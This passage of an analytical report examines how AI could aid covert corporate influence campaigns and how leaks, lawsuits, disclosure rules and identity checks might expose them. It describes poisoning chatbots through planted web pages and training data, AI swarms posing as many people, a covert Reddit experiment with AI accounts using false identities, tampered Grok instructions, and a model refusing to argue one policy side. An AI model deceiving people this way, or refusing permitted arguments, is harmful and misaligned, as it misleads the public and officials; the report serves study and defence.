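The AI was more persuasive than the debaters because it wrote more. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it lost its advantage over debaters they had coached, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The people it was persuading could hardly tell which claims were false, as the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had made things up.

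The AI also raised more money than human canvassers. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers increased donations by about 7 pence per person, and the AI increased them by 21 pence. Participants were giving away small sums they had just received, so the result may not apply to larger decisions.

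In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Persuasion that fades within months would do little for a plan like the American Petroleum Institute's, which aimed to make uncertainty part of the conventional wisdom, but it could be enough to influence a vote the following week.

These experiments mostly tested whether AI could win people over, but a company that wants to delay regulation may only need to make them unsure. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested whether chatbots could strengthen or weaken people's views on subjects such as housing and immigration. The chatbots reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but did not increase it on average. Some participants may have been too sure already to become much surer, but the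 result still suggests that it is easier to create doubt than to strengthen conviction.

### What hiding costs

Influence operations hide something, which can make them less persuasive. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an eight-week experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The secret arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 points.

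This doesn't mean that people prefer open persuasion, because the secret chatbot had to wait for the topic to come up, which may have happened rarely, while the open one could spend the whole conversation on it. But secrecy requires that limit, since a chatbot that kept turning the conversation to economic policy would soon look suspicious. The secret chatbot therefore had to give up the long, fact-filled exchange that persuades best.

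The tobacco companies' consultants argued openly in journals and hearings, and only the payments and the lawyers' help were secret. Experiments that warn people about AI persuasion test something similar, but their results conflict. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention* and *Toward Meaningful Transparency*, both from 2026, found that people changed their political views less after a warning that AI can persuade or a disclosure that the chatbot intended to. In *Just the Facts* (2026), which tried to talk people out of conspiracy beliefs, a similar disclosure made no detectable difference. However, the chatbot usually reduced belief by about 11 points, and the study's margin of error was wide enough that the disclosure could have removed half of that reduction without the researchers detecting it.

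None of these warnings named a company with a financial interest, and one that did would probably have more effect. Without that information, people may trust a chatbot more than a human advocate. According to Stanford's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* (2025), participants were more open to opposing arguments when they believed AI had written them, because they saw AI as more objective. To gain similar trust, Philip Morris had to search for scientists who seemed independent.

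### The sceptics' case

In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that people were exaggerating the danger from AI. Misleading content was already plentiful and cheap to produce, yet most people saw little of it, because they didn't look for it and mostly relied on established news sources. More content would therefore change little, since AI wouldn't make people pay attention to it or trust it. Better or more personalized content would also have little effect, because crude material already satisfied the people who wanted it, and earlier attempts to tailor messages to individuals had shown small effects.

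The experiments support them on tailoring but give less support to the claim about quality, because a good chatbot now persuades better than most of what campaigns used before. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that seven leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) accepts that AI persuades well but still thinks the main obstacle is getting people's attention.

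The cost figures that Simon cites fit this view. They come from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), which counted the cost of getting people into a conversation as well as the conversation itself. Persuading one voter cost an estimated $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaigning. If writing had been the main expense, software that writes almost for free should have saved far more.

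Participants in a study have also agreed to take part, usually for money. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections whose chatbot texted voters. Only 1.7% replied. If everyone who replied had moved by ten points, a typical laboratory result, average opinion among the targeted voters would have moved by less than 0.2 points.

Tadepalli also points out that Republicans paid for about 90% of the spending on AI-generated advertisements but did worse than the polls had predicted. This evidence is weak because many other things affect an election and advertisements are different from conversations. Tadepalli's evidence on foreign influence operations is stronger. When OpenAI first reported on five operations that had used its models, none had reached a substantial real audience, and some had used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts.

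But OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, so its reports miss successful cover-ups, just as the industry archives do. The UK's AI Security Institute explains in *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) that known examples of misuse illustrate the risk but don't show how effective AI influence might be.

One covert test did persuade people who weren't paid to listen. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit forum where users post their opinions and invite others to change them. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) reports that the accounts were more successful at changing minds than about 98% of human users. Some posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. The forum's users had asked for arguments, however, so the experiment shows what false identities can do once somebody is listening, but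 not how to get a stranger's attention.

The sceptics are probably right about a company that wants to persuade millions of uninterested people. Their argument is weaker where a campaign can use attention or trust that already exists. AI gives campaigns a way to reach the existing audiences of online communities, newspapers and popular chatbots.

### Invented crowds

The first way AI could change beliefs is by posing as many different people. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI swarm as a group of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, work towards a shared goal and adapt to the reactions they get. The agents need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms at once.

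Such a swarm might first map an online community and learn what its members believe and how they talk. Its agents would then join, take part in ordinary conversations and gradually introduce the sponsor's view in different words. They could try many versions of the message and repeat the ones people liked. Older fake accounts were often easy to spot because they posted the same text at the same time, but there would be no obvious reason for the swarm's accounts to resemble one another.

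The main danger is that people treat agreement as evidence. Suppose a reader starts with even odds on a claim and thinks each commenter is right 60% of the time. Each independent commenter who agrees with the claim multiplies the odds by 1.5, so ten of them should make the reader about 98% confident. But if one operator controls all ten and would have posted the same opinion whether or not the claim was true, their agreement tells the reader nothing about the claim. The 130/10 Club and Californians for Scientific Integrity relied on people making this mistake, but an AI swarm could also give each invented member a history and a personality.

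So far, the idea that AI can change what the public, journalists and officials believe is mostly a prediction. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They expect people to stay in charge at first and use AI to translate messages, vary them and produce more of them. One state-backed campaign produced more articles when it adopted AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility.

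Fake accounts also have a poor record at changing minds. In 2016 a Russian organisation ran a large covert operation on Twitter, but 1% of users saw 70% of its posts, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. According to Tadepalli, a watchdog group called the Midas Project found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the chipmaker Nvidia should be allowed to sell to China. This is the closest recent case to an industry campaign, but Tadepalli doubts that the accounts changed anyone's mind.

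An AI-driven influence campaign could fool reporters or legislators without persuading the public. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues warn that journalists and policymakers who use social media to judge public opinion could mistake an invented consensus for a real one.

### Invented experts

The American Petroleum Institute's 1998 plan proposed recruiting and training five scientists to speak to the press. A campaign can now try to use AI to create fictitious scientists instead. Many reporters find sources through services that forward their questions to people who want to be quoted, and a language model can answer these questions in seconds, under any name and with any claimed qualifications.

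In April 2025 the trade magazine Press Gazette investigated Barbara Santini, supposedly an Oxford-educated psychologist, whom many British news outlets had quoted. The magazine could not confirm that she existed or held the degree, and several outlets removed her comments. Her profile was connected to an online sex-toy shop. The purpose was probably commercial, since links from news sites help a shop rank higher in search results.

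An industry could use the same method to get an invented toxicologist quoted in a newspaper, reassuring readers about a chemical. This matters under the scarce-input test because the method appears to supply credentials, which AI otherwise can't provide. But it works only if nobody checks whether the expert exists. An invented toxicologist has no colleagues or laboratory, can't testify at a hearing and would embarrass the sponsor if anyone found out. A company with a lot to lose might still prefer a real scientist who sincerely agrees with it and can take a reporter's call. Invented experts seem more useful for minor stories, where reporters are in a hurry and the quotation is only a detail.

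### Text written for chatbots

A sponsor can also write for chatbots. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, republishes articles across hundreds of web addresses. The sites are awkward to use and have few human readers, so Schroeder, Cha and colleagues think they are aimed mainly at the software that collects text for language models.

Such text can reach a chatbot's answer in two ways. A developer may include it in the data used to train the next model, which then learns the claim. Or the chatbot may find the page in a web search while answering a question and repeat the claim. The second way is faster because it doesn't require a new model.

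Tests of how often chatbots repeat the Pravda network's false claims have produced different results. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten chatbots repeated these claims in 33% of their answers. Later that year Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found that chatbots repeated such claims in 5% of answers and cited the network's sites in 8%. NewsGuard tested only claims that the network had spread, and some of its questions were leading or asked for false stories, which probably explains much of the gap. Alyukov and colleagues also found that chatbots tended to cite the network when better sources on a topic were scarce.

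A small test in February 2026 supports the same conclusion. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a web page naming himself the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI search were repeating the claim, presumably because nobody else had written about the subject. The Pravda network has published millions of articles, but on topics that real newspapers cover every day.

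An industry campaign would often have Germain's advantage of few competing pages. There may be thousands of independent pages about smoking but hardly any about a new industrial chemical. A manufacturer that published most of the text about its chemical could control a chatbot's answers much as Robert Kehoe controlled lead research. It could do this openly, using accurate but carefully chosen studies. The effect would weaken once independent researchers published enough to compete.

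Planted text in training data is harder to detect and remove. Daniel Alber and colleagues reported in 2025 that replacing 0.001% of a model's training text with medical misinformation made the model more likely to give harmful answers. They controlled the training data, whereas an outsider would need a developer to collect the planted pages and fail to filter them out.

### Owners and advertisers

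Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that AI companies could influence disputes by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Models already differ in what they will argue for. *Toward Meaningful Transparency* reports a test in which an OpenAI model refused to argue for a flat income tax in five of ten trial runs. The refusals may only reflect a cautious rule about political campaigning, but they gave the tax's opponents an advantage.

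The clearest cases of someone biasing a company's own chatbot involve Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. In February 2025 users discovered an instruction for it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. That May it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. The company blamed an employee for the first change and an unauthorised edit for the second. People noticed both quickly because the effects were crude.

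A subtler tilt could last longer, and the experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests how large its effect might be. A shift of 1 point is tiny for each user, but across 50 million users it would be equivalent to half a million people changing sides on one policy. AI companies have a stake in policy because governments are now trying to regulate them. Nobody seems to have shown that a company has tilted its model's answers about AI regulation. A company that did so would control both the message and the audience, which Ethyl and Philip Morris never did.

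Advertisers have less control, at least for now. OpenAI began showing advertisements to some American ChatGPT users in February 2026 and says they appear separately from answers and don't affect them. The separation matters because advertising inside an answer is hard to spot. In a 2024 experiment with 179 people, Brian Tang and colleagues found that participants often failed to notice sponsored products in a chatbot's answers, and even preferred the answers that contained them. Mobil's columns in the *New York Times*, by contrast, appeared in a space that readers could recognise as paid.

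### When only a few people decide

Most of the sceptics' evidence concerns millions of voters, but a regulatory campaign may need to persuade only a handful of officials. The appliance rules in Southern California would have passed with two more votes. The 1973 lead rule might never have appeared without one budget official who read the evidence. Even a method that works on one person in ten could change the outcome in such cases.

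A chatbot is probably not the best way to reach officials. An air-quality board member is unlikely to spend 14 minutes texting with a stranger's chatbot, while a lobbyist can often get a meeting. AI might not make the lobbyist much more persuasive, either. The elite debaters improved by only about one point after practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, and that difference could have been chance. A lobbyist in a meeting would also speak at human speed, and at that speed the AI had no advantage over the debaters.

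Written submissions are different because the law requires officials to read them. A campaign doesn't have to compete for officials' attention, and it can use a language model to fill the submissions with as many claims as it wants.

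## Would leaks, lawsuits and penalties still expose a campaign?

An official can check the claims in a submission without learning who ordered it or what the sponsor's own scientists found. In the tobacco case, a leak and then lawsuits revealed both. The leak and lawsuits worked because the companies had written down their plans and shown them to many people, one of whom was willing to copy them. The companies were also still in business when states with enough money for long lawsuits sued them.

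### Fewer people who could leak

Merrell Williams, who copied the Brown & Williamson papers, was a paralegal hired by a law firm that worked for the company to sort its documents. He had no part in the company's research or publicity. A language model can now do that sorting, and AI agents can write critiques and run analyses that once needed outside consultants, so only a few people in a campaign may need to know who the sponsor is.

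A campaign's chance of staying secret depends on how many people know about it and how long it lasts. Suppose each person who knows has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking in any given year. With 100 people, the chance of a leak over 20 years is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. With five people it is under 10%, and if those five finish in six months it is about 0.25%.

People don't leak at random, and a sponsor can more easily select five loyal people than 100. But while Williams smuggled out a few thousand pages, an employee today could copy millions of files in an afternoon.

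Using AI also creates written evidence. A tobacco executive could tell a consultant over lunch what result the company hoped for, but someone has to give an AI agent that goal as an instruction, which the software often stores. If an agent runs 100 analyses and reports one, its log may contain the other 99, which a human analyst might never have saved. A complete log would be better evidence of this kind of specification search than most of what the tobacco archives contain.

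### Can a plaintiff get the logs?

American courts mostly treat AI chats like any other document. A party to a lawsuit can obtain them if they are relevant, not privileged and worth the cost of producing, according to Williams Mullen's *AI Tools, Legal Advice and the Limits of Attorney-Client Privilege* (2026). The chats could stay secret under attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications with a lawyer for legal advice, or under the "work product" rule, which covers material prepared for a lawsuit.

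In *United States v. Heppner*, a federal judge in New York gave what seems to be the first ruling on whether these protections cover chats with a public AI service (Rakoff, 2026). Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had used Anthropic's Claude to write reports on a possible defence. Federal agents seized about 31 documents that recorded the chats. Judge Rakoff held that neither protection applied, because Claude is not a lawyer, Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose chats, and Heppner had acted without his lawyers' direction.

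Other courts have been more protective. Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?* counts at least eight opinions in about four months, none yet reviewed on appeal. Several shielded the chats of people representing themselves. In *Assini v. Hayward*, the court cancelled a subpoena to OpenAI for one such person's ChatGPT records. In *Tate Group v. Legacy Automotive*, the court protected most of a company representative's chats but ordered the company to list every document from the case that it had shared with ChatGPT.

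Most of these rulings would do little to protect an influence operation, because they cover preparation for a lawsuit. Someone who asks a chatbot for 500 letters against an air-quality rule is preparing for a vote instead, so most of the rulings wouldn't apply.

Rakoff wrote that if a lawyer had told Heppner to use Claude, it might have counted as the lawyer's agent, and privilege might have applied. So a sponsor could put its lawyers in charge of the AI agents and claim that the logs are legal advice. Tobacco companies tried something similar when they let lawyers run their "special projects". Courts can reject such a claim if the client used the lawyers to further a fraud, and a Minnesota judge released tens of thousands of tobacco documents on that ground in 1998. But the state already had millions of other pages to help it show the fraud.

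Experts who testify have less protection. The Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, is suing Shell over flood risks at a fuel terminal in Connecticut. Its expert is Naomi Oreskes, the historian who helped to compare Exxon's advertisements with its research. Her team used GPT-4o to find relevant files among those Shell had handed over. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the group to disclose the prompts because they were part of her method. The law firm Dechert says this appears to be the first such order from a federal court.

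A district judge upheld the order in November and set a deadline of 18 December, according to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026). By the same reasoning, an industry's expert witness would have to reveal the prompts behind a hostile re-analysis, but a consultant who only writes to a journal would not.

The Shell case also shows how easily evidence can disappear. The environmental group says nobody stored the prompts. *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI* (Clark, 2026) reports that the magistrate judge warned of possible sanctions if that is false. A careful academic team with no apparent reason to hide its prompts may have kept no full record of them, so a campaign that wanted to hide its own could presumably do the same. Companies are legally required to keep documents once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit, but a short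 campaign may have deleted its chats before then.

Chat logs can also last longer than their users planned. Rakoff cited a January 2026 ruling, in a copyright case against OpenAI, that users have no substantial privacy interest in chats the company keeps in the normal course of business. That November, Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play characters, planned to auction its platform along with private chats from more than 21 million US accounts. A coalition of 42 attorneys general objected (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns*, 2026). Those chats are unlikely to contain corporate plans, but a sponsor can't be sure who will own its chat history in ten years.

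### What AI companies can see

AI companies can read their own logs without a lawsuit. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on influence operations whose accounts it closed, and some of its findings resemble the tobacco memos. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (OpenAI, October 2026) describes a Russian operation, "Dark Clark", that ran a supposed research centre in Latin America. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for an unknown superior, and that in most cases OpenAI did not see them creating campaign material.

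Such reports can reveal a plan, its targets and its claimed successes. They are less reliable about results, because people who report to a superior have reason to exaggerate. Other operators have been equally careless. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who asked ChatGPT to polish work reports containing their security precautions. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes another case, in which a person linked to Chinese law enforcement had ChatGPT edit status reports on covert operations.

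People who work for a front may have nothing to leak. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that Dark Clark's local staff apparently believed in the research centre and did honest work for it, and that much of what it published was their own research. The scientists whose grants the tobacco companies quietly controlled were in a similar position. A detector for AI-written text would have missed most of the centre's output.

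Few of the published cases involve companies that sell influence. In 2024 OpenAI and Meta traced fake accounts posing as Jewish students and African Americans to Stoic, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv, according to Michigan Public (2024). It took insiders to point to the client. The *New York Times* later used officials' accounts and documents to report that an Israeli ministry had paid about $2 million for the campaign, which the ministry denied.

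In 2025, Anthropic described an operation that more closely resembled an industry campaign. A commercial service had used Claude to run more than 100 invented personas on social media for several clients, and to decide when each should comment on or share a post. One client's accounts praised the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business and criticised European regulation. Anthropic did not name the clients.

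An AI company sees only what customers do with its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) mentions a probably Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other companies' models. Investigators can fill some gaps by searching online for the content an operation produced. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) connected banned accounts to the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel that had copied academic work and reached only small audiences. But similar content is weak evidence of a common operator. OpenAI found that two Chinese operations had posted the same images but could not conclusively link them.

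If a sponsor downloads a model and runs it on its own computers, no AI company has a log of its use. Investigators would then have to rely on the sponsor's files, its payments and whatever it published. Since a small downloadable model can already persuade about as well as GPT-4o did in 2024, a careful operator would lose little persuasiveness by using one. The operators described in AI companies' reports are therefore probably the less careful ones.

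These reports would also miss much of an industry campaign, even one that used ChatGPT for everything. A request for a critical review of an air-pollution study looks the same whether it comes from a sponsor or an honest scientist. AI companies are lobbying over their own regulation too, and they can't be expected to report on themselves.

### The GoLaxy documents

Leaks still happen, and one showed how a seller of AI-driven influence described its product. In August 2025 Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University reported on 399 pages of documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company. The documents describe a system that collects people's social-media posts, builds profiles of those people and produces tailored messages for realistic fake accounts to send. They also indicate that GoLaxy had worked on Hong Kong and Taiwan, and had profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress.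 The company denied running such operations.

The GoLaxy papers are good evidence of what somebody thought worth building and selling, but they provide little evidence of whether it worked. A firm that wants contracts has an incentive to make its software sound powerful, and collecting profiles of politicians is not the same as targeting them.

GoLaxy's system reportedly used a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download. If so, American AI companies could not have found it in their logs, and a leak was one of the few ways to learn about it. Despite the automation, GoLaxy still needed proposals and product descriptions to sell its system to people. A company that built such a system for its own use could write down much less.

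### Who pays for fake comments?

The campaign against net neutrality is the clearest test of penalties. In 2021 the New York Attorney General's office made three of the firms that supplied fake comments pay about $4.4 million. In 2023 three more, LCX Digital Media, Lead ID and Ifficient, agreed to pay $615,000, according to Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023). The office did not penalise the broadband companies that paid for the campaign, because it had found no evidence that they knew about the false names.

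Techdirt calls the 2023 penalty a slap on the wrist. For the vendors as a group, that judgment seems too harsh, because the two rounds of penalties totaled about $5 million, more than the $4.2 million the whole campaign cost. Some of the firms also worked on other campaigns, so their total fees may have been larger. Penalties of that size might make a vendor check the names it uses.

Penalties give a sponsor much less reason to worry. Suppose a two-year delay is worth $20 million to a company, and there is a one in four chance that an investigator will trace the false comments to it. A fine would have to exceed $80 million to outweigh the expected gain. In New York, the sponsors paid no fine. AI could make penalties even less of a deterrent if it lets sponsors replace established vendors, which have assets to lose, with temporary companies or foreign operators. OpenAI penalized Dark Clark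 by closing its accounts.

California has not yet imposed a fine. In early 2026, campaigners asked Attorney General Rob Bonta and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate the emails to the South Coast air district. Sierra Club's *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* suggests the campaign may have broken laws on consumer protection, identity fraud or public participation. Twenty-two state and local officials later repeated the request, asked for the Bay Area campaign to be investigated too, and wrote to three more district attorneys, according to the Sierra Club.

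No formal investigation had begun when Takemura reported on the dispute, and Bonta does not appear to have announced one by early December 2026. Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI in September, but *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) connects it to OpenAI's own AI models and the break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. The office had announced that investigation only a month earlier, so it can act quickly when it chooses to.

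A prosecutor matters more here than in the tobacco cases because nobody here has a large loss to recover, as Mississippi did then. A resident whose name appeared on one false email has lost little money and might spend thousands of dollars to find out who sent it. A prosecutor could use a subpoena to get CiviClick's contracts and invoices, any records of consent, and the name of whoever paid.

### Would exposure come in time?

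The tobacco industry's internal papers took about four decades to come out. Campaigns that use false names can be exposed much faster because investigators can check the name on each message, a weakness that Philip Morris's secret consultants did not have. The South Coast district noticed suspicious wording and metadata, and campaigners have since used its public records to build a search tool that lets residents look for comments filed under their names.

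| Campaign | Decision | When the deception came out | Is the sponsor known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco plan of 1953 | Many, over four decades | From 1994 | Yes, from the start |
| Net neutrality comments | December 2017 | False names in 2017, the full campaign in 2021 | Yes, since 2021 |
| South Coast emails | June 2025 | By February 2026 | No |
| Bay Area emails | November 2026 | March 2026 | Only partly |
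| North Carolina pipeline emails | 2025 | Before the vote | Yes |

A comment campaign needs to stay secret only until the vote. The campaign behind the South Coast emails did, and newspapers got the records about eight months after the board had rejected the rules. Exposure alone doesn't revive the rules, though the district could take them up again.

Early exposure isn't always enough either. New York's attorney general announced an investigation into the false net neutrality comments in November 2017, and the FCC repealed the rules the next month anyway. The Bay Area board knew about the false emails for months before it delayed its rule, though it also had other reasons to delay. Exposure seems to have mattered most in North Carolina, where the commissioners found out before they voted.

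Campaigns to dispute scientific evidence usually last for years, which gives leaks and lawsuits more time to expose them. Massachusetts's 2019 case against ExxonMobil is still producing evidence. *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil* (Kusnetz, 2026) reports that court filings include previously unreleased company documents.

Exposure through lawsuits depends on courts letting the cases continue. *They're pulling out all the stops* (Sanders, 2026) describes a coordinated effort by the fossil-fuel industry and its allies to end climate lawsuits. It appeared in a publication of the Center for Climate Integrity, which supports the lawsuits. Law360's *Justices Fret Any Climate Tort Ruling Will Open Pandora's Box* reports that at the Supreme Court's October hearing on Boulder's claim, the justices struggled to distinguish climate suits from those over tobacco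 and opioids. If the court blocks the climate suits, oil companies will avoid damages and can keep many of their remaining files private.

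## Would disclosure, identity checks and independent research still protect decisions?

Lawsuits usually open a company's files long after the decision the company wanted to influence, so officials also need measures that work before they decide, such as funding statements, checks on commenters' names and independent studies. Most of these measures are older than AI, and the tobacco companies found ways around several of them.

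### Naming who paid

Most medical journals ask authors to declare who funded their work, so that readers can allow for results the sponsor may have left out. In a 2012 experiment, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues showed 269 doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The odds that a doctor would prescribe the drug were about half as high when industry had funded the trial as when the US government had. But the doctors marked down rigorous industry trials as well as weak ones, so the funding statements did not improve their judgment. Leslie John and colleagues (2019) found that reviewers at an emergency-medicine journal gave papers similar scores whether or not they saw the authors' declarations.

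A true disclosure statement can also omit important facts, as the note under Peter Lee's study did with the tobacco lawyers. AI adds a different problem because it reduces the payments there are to disclose. If a company runs 20 analyses on its own computers for $34, there is no grant to declare.

Lobbying registers can also show who is paying, sometimes before a decision is made. Green found Chevron's payment to the Bay Area Council in lobbying disclosures and reported it in October 2026, a month before the air board delayed its water-heater rule. The council wanted the air district to do more economic studies for all future rules. Environmental campaigners say this could help refineries, which may explain why Chevron would care about a dispute over water heaters, but the disclosures did not show what the payment was for.

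The US federal lobbying register has a larger gap, because it leaves out written comments filed in a public proceeding and money spent on getting citizens to write. Congress or a state could require companies like CiviClick to name the client on every message they send, whether a person or a language model wrote it. Such a rule has a precedent, since in 1954 the Supreme Court upheld a disclosure law that it read as covering "an artificially stimulated letter campaign".

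### Labelling what AI wrote

Some newer laws instead require people to disclose the use of AI. California's bot law took effect in July 2019. It bans using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or "influence a vote in an election", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026). An air board's vote isn't an election, so the law would not cover a bot that wrote to the board.

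California's AI Transparency Act, in force since 2 August 2026, requires large AI companies to put hidden marks in their output, but only in images, video and audio, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026). The companies must also offer a free tool that detects their content. The California Legislature's *AB 853* describes the tool as covering the same three media, so it would not have to identify a suspicious email as AI-written.

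The European Union's rules do cover text. Article 50 of its AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, and requires AI companies to mark their systems' output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. An amendment published in July (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026)) gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply (Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026)). Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must also label it visibly.

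The exceptions would exempt much of an influence operation from labelling. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2026) counts text as published only if a fairly large number of unrelated people can read it, and it excludes private correspondence, so a private email to an official needs no label. Published text also needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* explains that this review must be substantive, and that any material change by AI afterwards cancels the exception. A front group could meet that standard by paying a toxicologist to edit its reports. The reports would then need no label, and readers would not learn that the toxicologist was paid.

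Even if everyone complied, readers would learn little from an AI label about who was behind a text. Suppose 10% of the letters to a board come from a paid campaign, and AI helped to write 90% of those letters and 60% of the genuine ones. A label then raises the chance that a letter came from the campaign from 10% to only 14%, because ordinary people use AI too. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote California's act, has warned that visible labels can also make anything unlabelled seem authentic. That could include a letter that a tobacco consultant wrote without AI.

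Labelling a message as AI-written doesn't seem to make it less persuasive either. In a 2025 experiment with about 1,600 Americans, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues found that such labels made no detectable difference to the effect of policy messages, although most participants believed the labels.

These weaknesses would remain even if officials could always recognise AI-written text. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas found in 2025 that the best commercial detector made very few mistakes on longer passages. But with a false-alarm rate of 1%, an agency would wrongly flag 200 of 20,000 letters that people had written themselves. Even when the detector was right, it would show only that software had written a letter, not who had commissioned it.

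### Checking that commenters are real

A false name is deceptive however the sender wrote the letter, so it is a better target for regulation than AI-written text. California's newest law, Senator Cabaldon's bill, covers false names only when AI is involved. Signed on 30 September 2026, it makes it illegal to knowingly use AI to pretend that a real person contacted a government agency. Residents may still use AI for their own comments if they don't send an unusual number of them (GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026)).

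A prosecutor would have to prove that the sender used AI. CiviClick's chief executive denies using it in the South Coast campaign. Under the new law, not having used AI would be a defence even if every name had been false, though older laws on identity fraud might still apply. The section with the ban sets no penalty. The law lets agencies check for AI with the detection tools from the Transparency Act, but those tools aren't required to work on text.

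Federal agencies began looking for simpler checks after the net neutrality comments of 2017. According to *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments*, about a third of those comments came from temporary or disposable email domains, and about ten million came from senders who submitted more than one. The article grew out of a report to the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure. In 2021 the conference recommended software that groups duplicate comments and tests to keep out bots. It also recommended letting people have comments falsely submitted in their names removed or made anonymous.

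The bot tests have weakened the most. In 2024, Andreas Plesner and colleagues at ETH Zurich built software that solved every picture puzzle it was given in a widely used Google test.

The South Coast air district is considering human verification for every submission, according to Planning Magazine. Experts the magazine interviewed suggested asking for a postcode or for the commenter's stake in the issue, and letting people stay anonymous once the agency has checked them. A contractor with a marketing list could easily supply a postcode. Requiring commenters to open a link sent to their own email would make it harder to impersonate real people, but it wouldn't stop a campaign that invents people and gives them new email accounts.

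Stricter checks would stop more fraud, but they would also keep more citizens from commenting. Some people, such as a gas-company employee who supports an electric-heating rule, have good reason to hide their names. California's open-meetings law lets people comment under an alias. The civil-liberties groups Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition opposed Cabaldon's bill partly because officials might have to question commenters to find out whether they had used AI. Identity checks could also shut out people without a suitable phone or identity document.

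In 2024 Steven Adler and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials", which would let people prove online that they were real without revealing who they were. But people could still lend or sell their credentials, and a credential would not show who had organised a campaign.

An agency can also check a random sample of commenters. If 30% of the letters in a campaign used false names, 20 replies would have a 99.9% chance of revealing at least one. But only five of the 172 people whom the South Coast staff contacted replied. At that rate, the staff would need to contact almost 700 people to get 20 replies. It might be quicker to require the campaign company to produce its record of each sender's consent and check a sample of those records.

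### Agencies that read comments with AI

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a language model to judge whether each comment on a proposed rule supports it, opposes it or is neutral. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments by category and sentiment, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026).

Counting supporters and opponents in this way is risky. A chart showing 95% opposition could lead officials to treat comments as votes, and a campaign using false names could produce that figure. Using the software only to group letters by argument would be safer.

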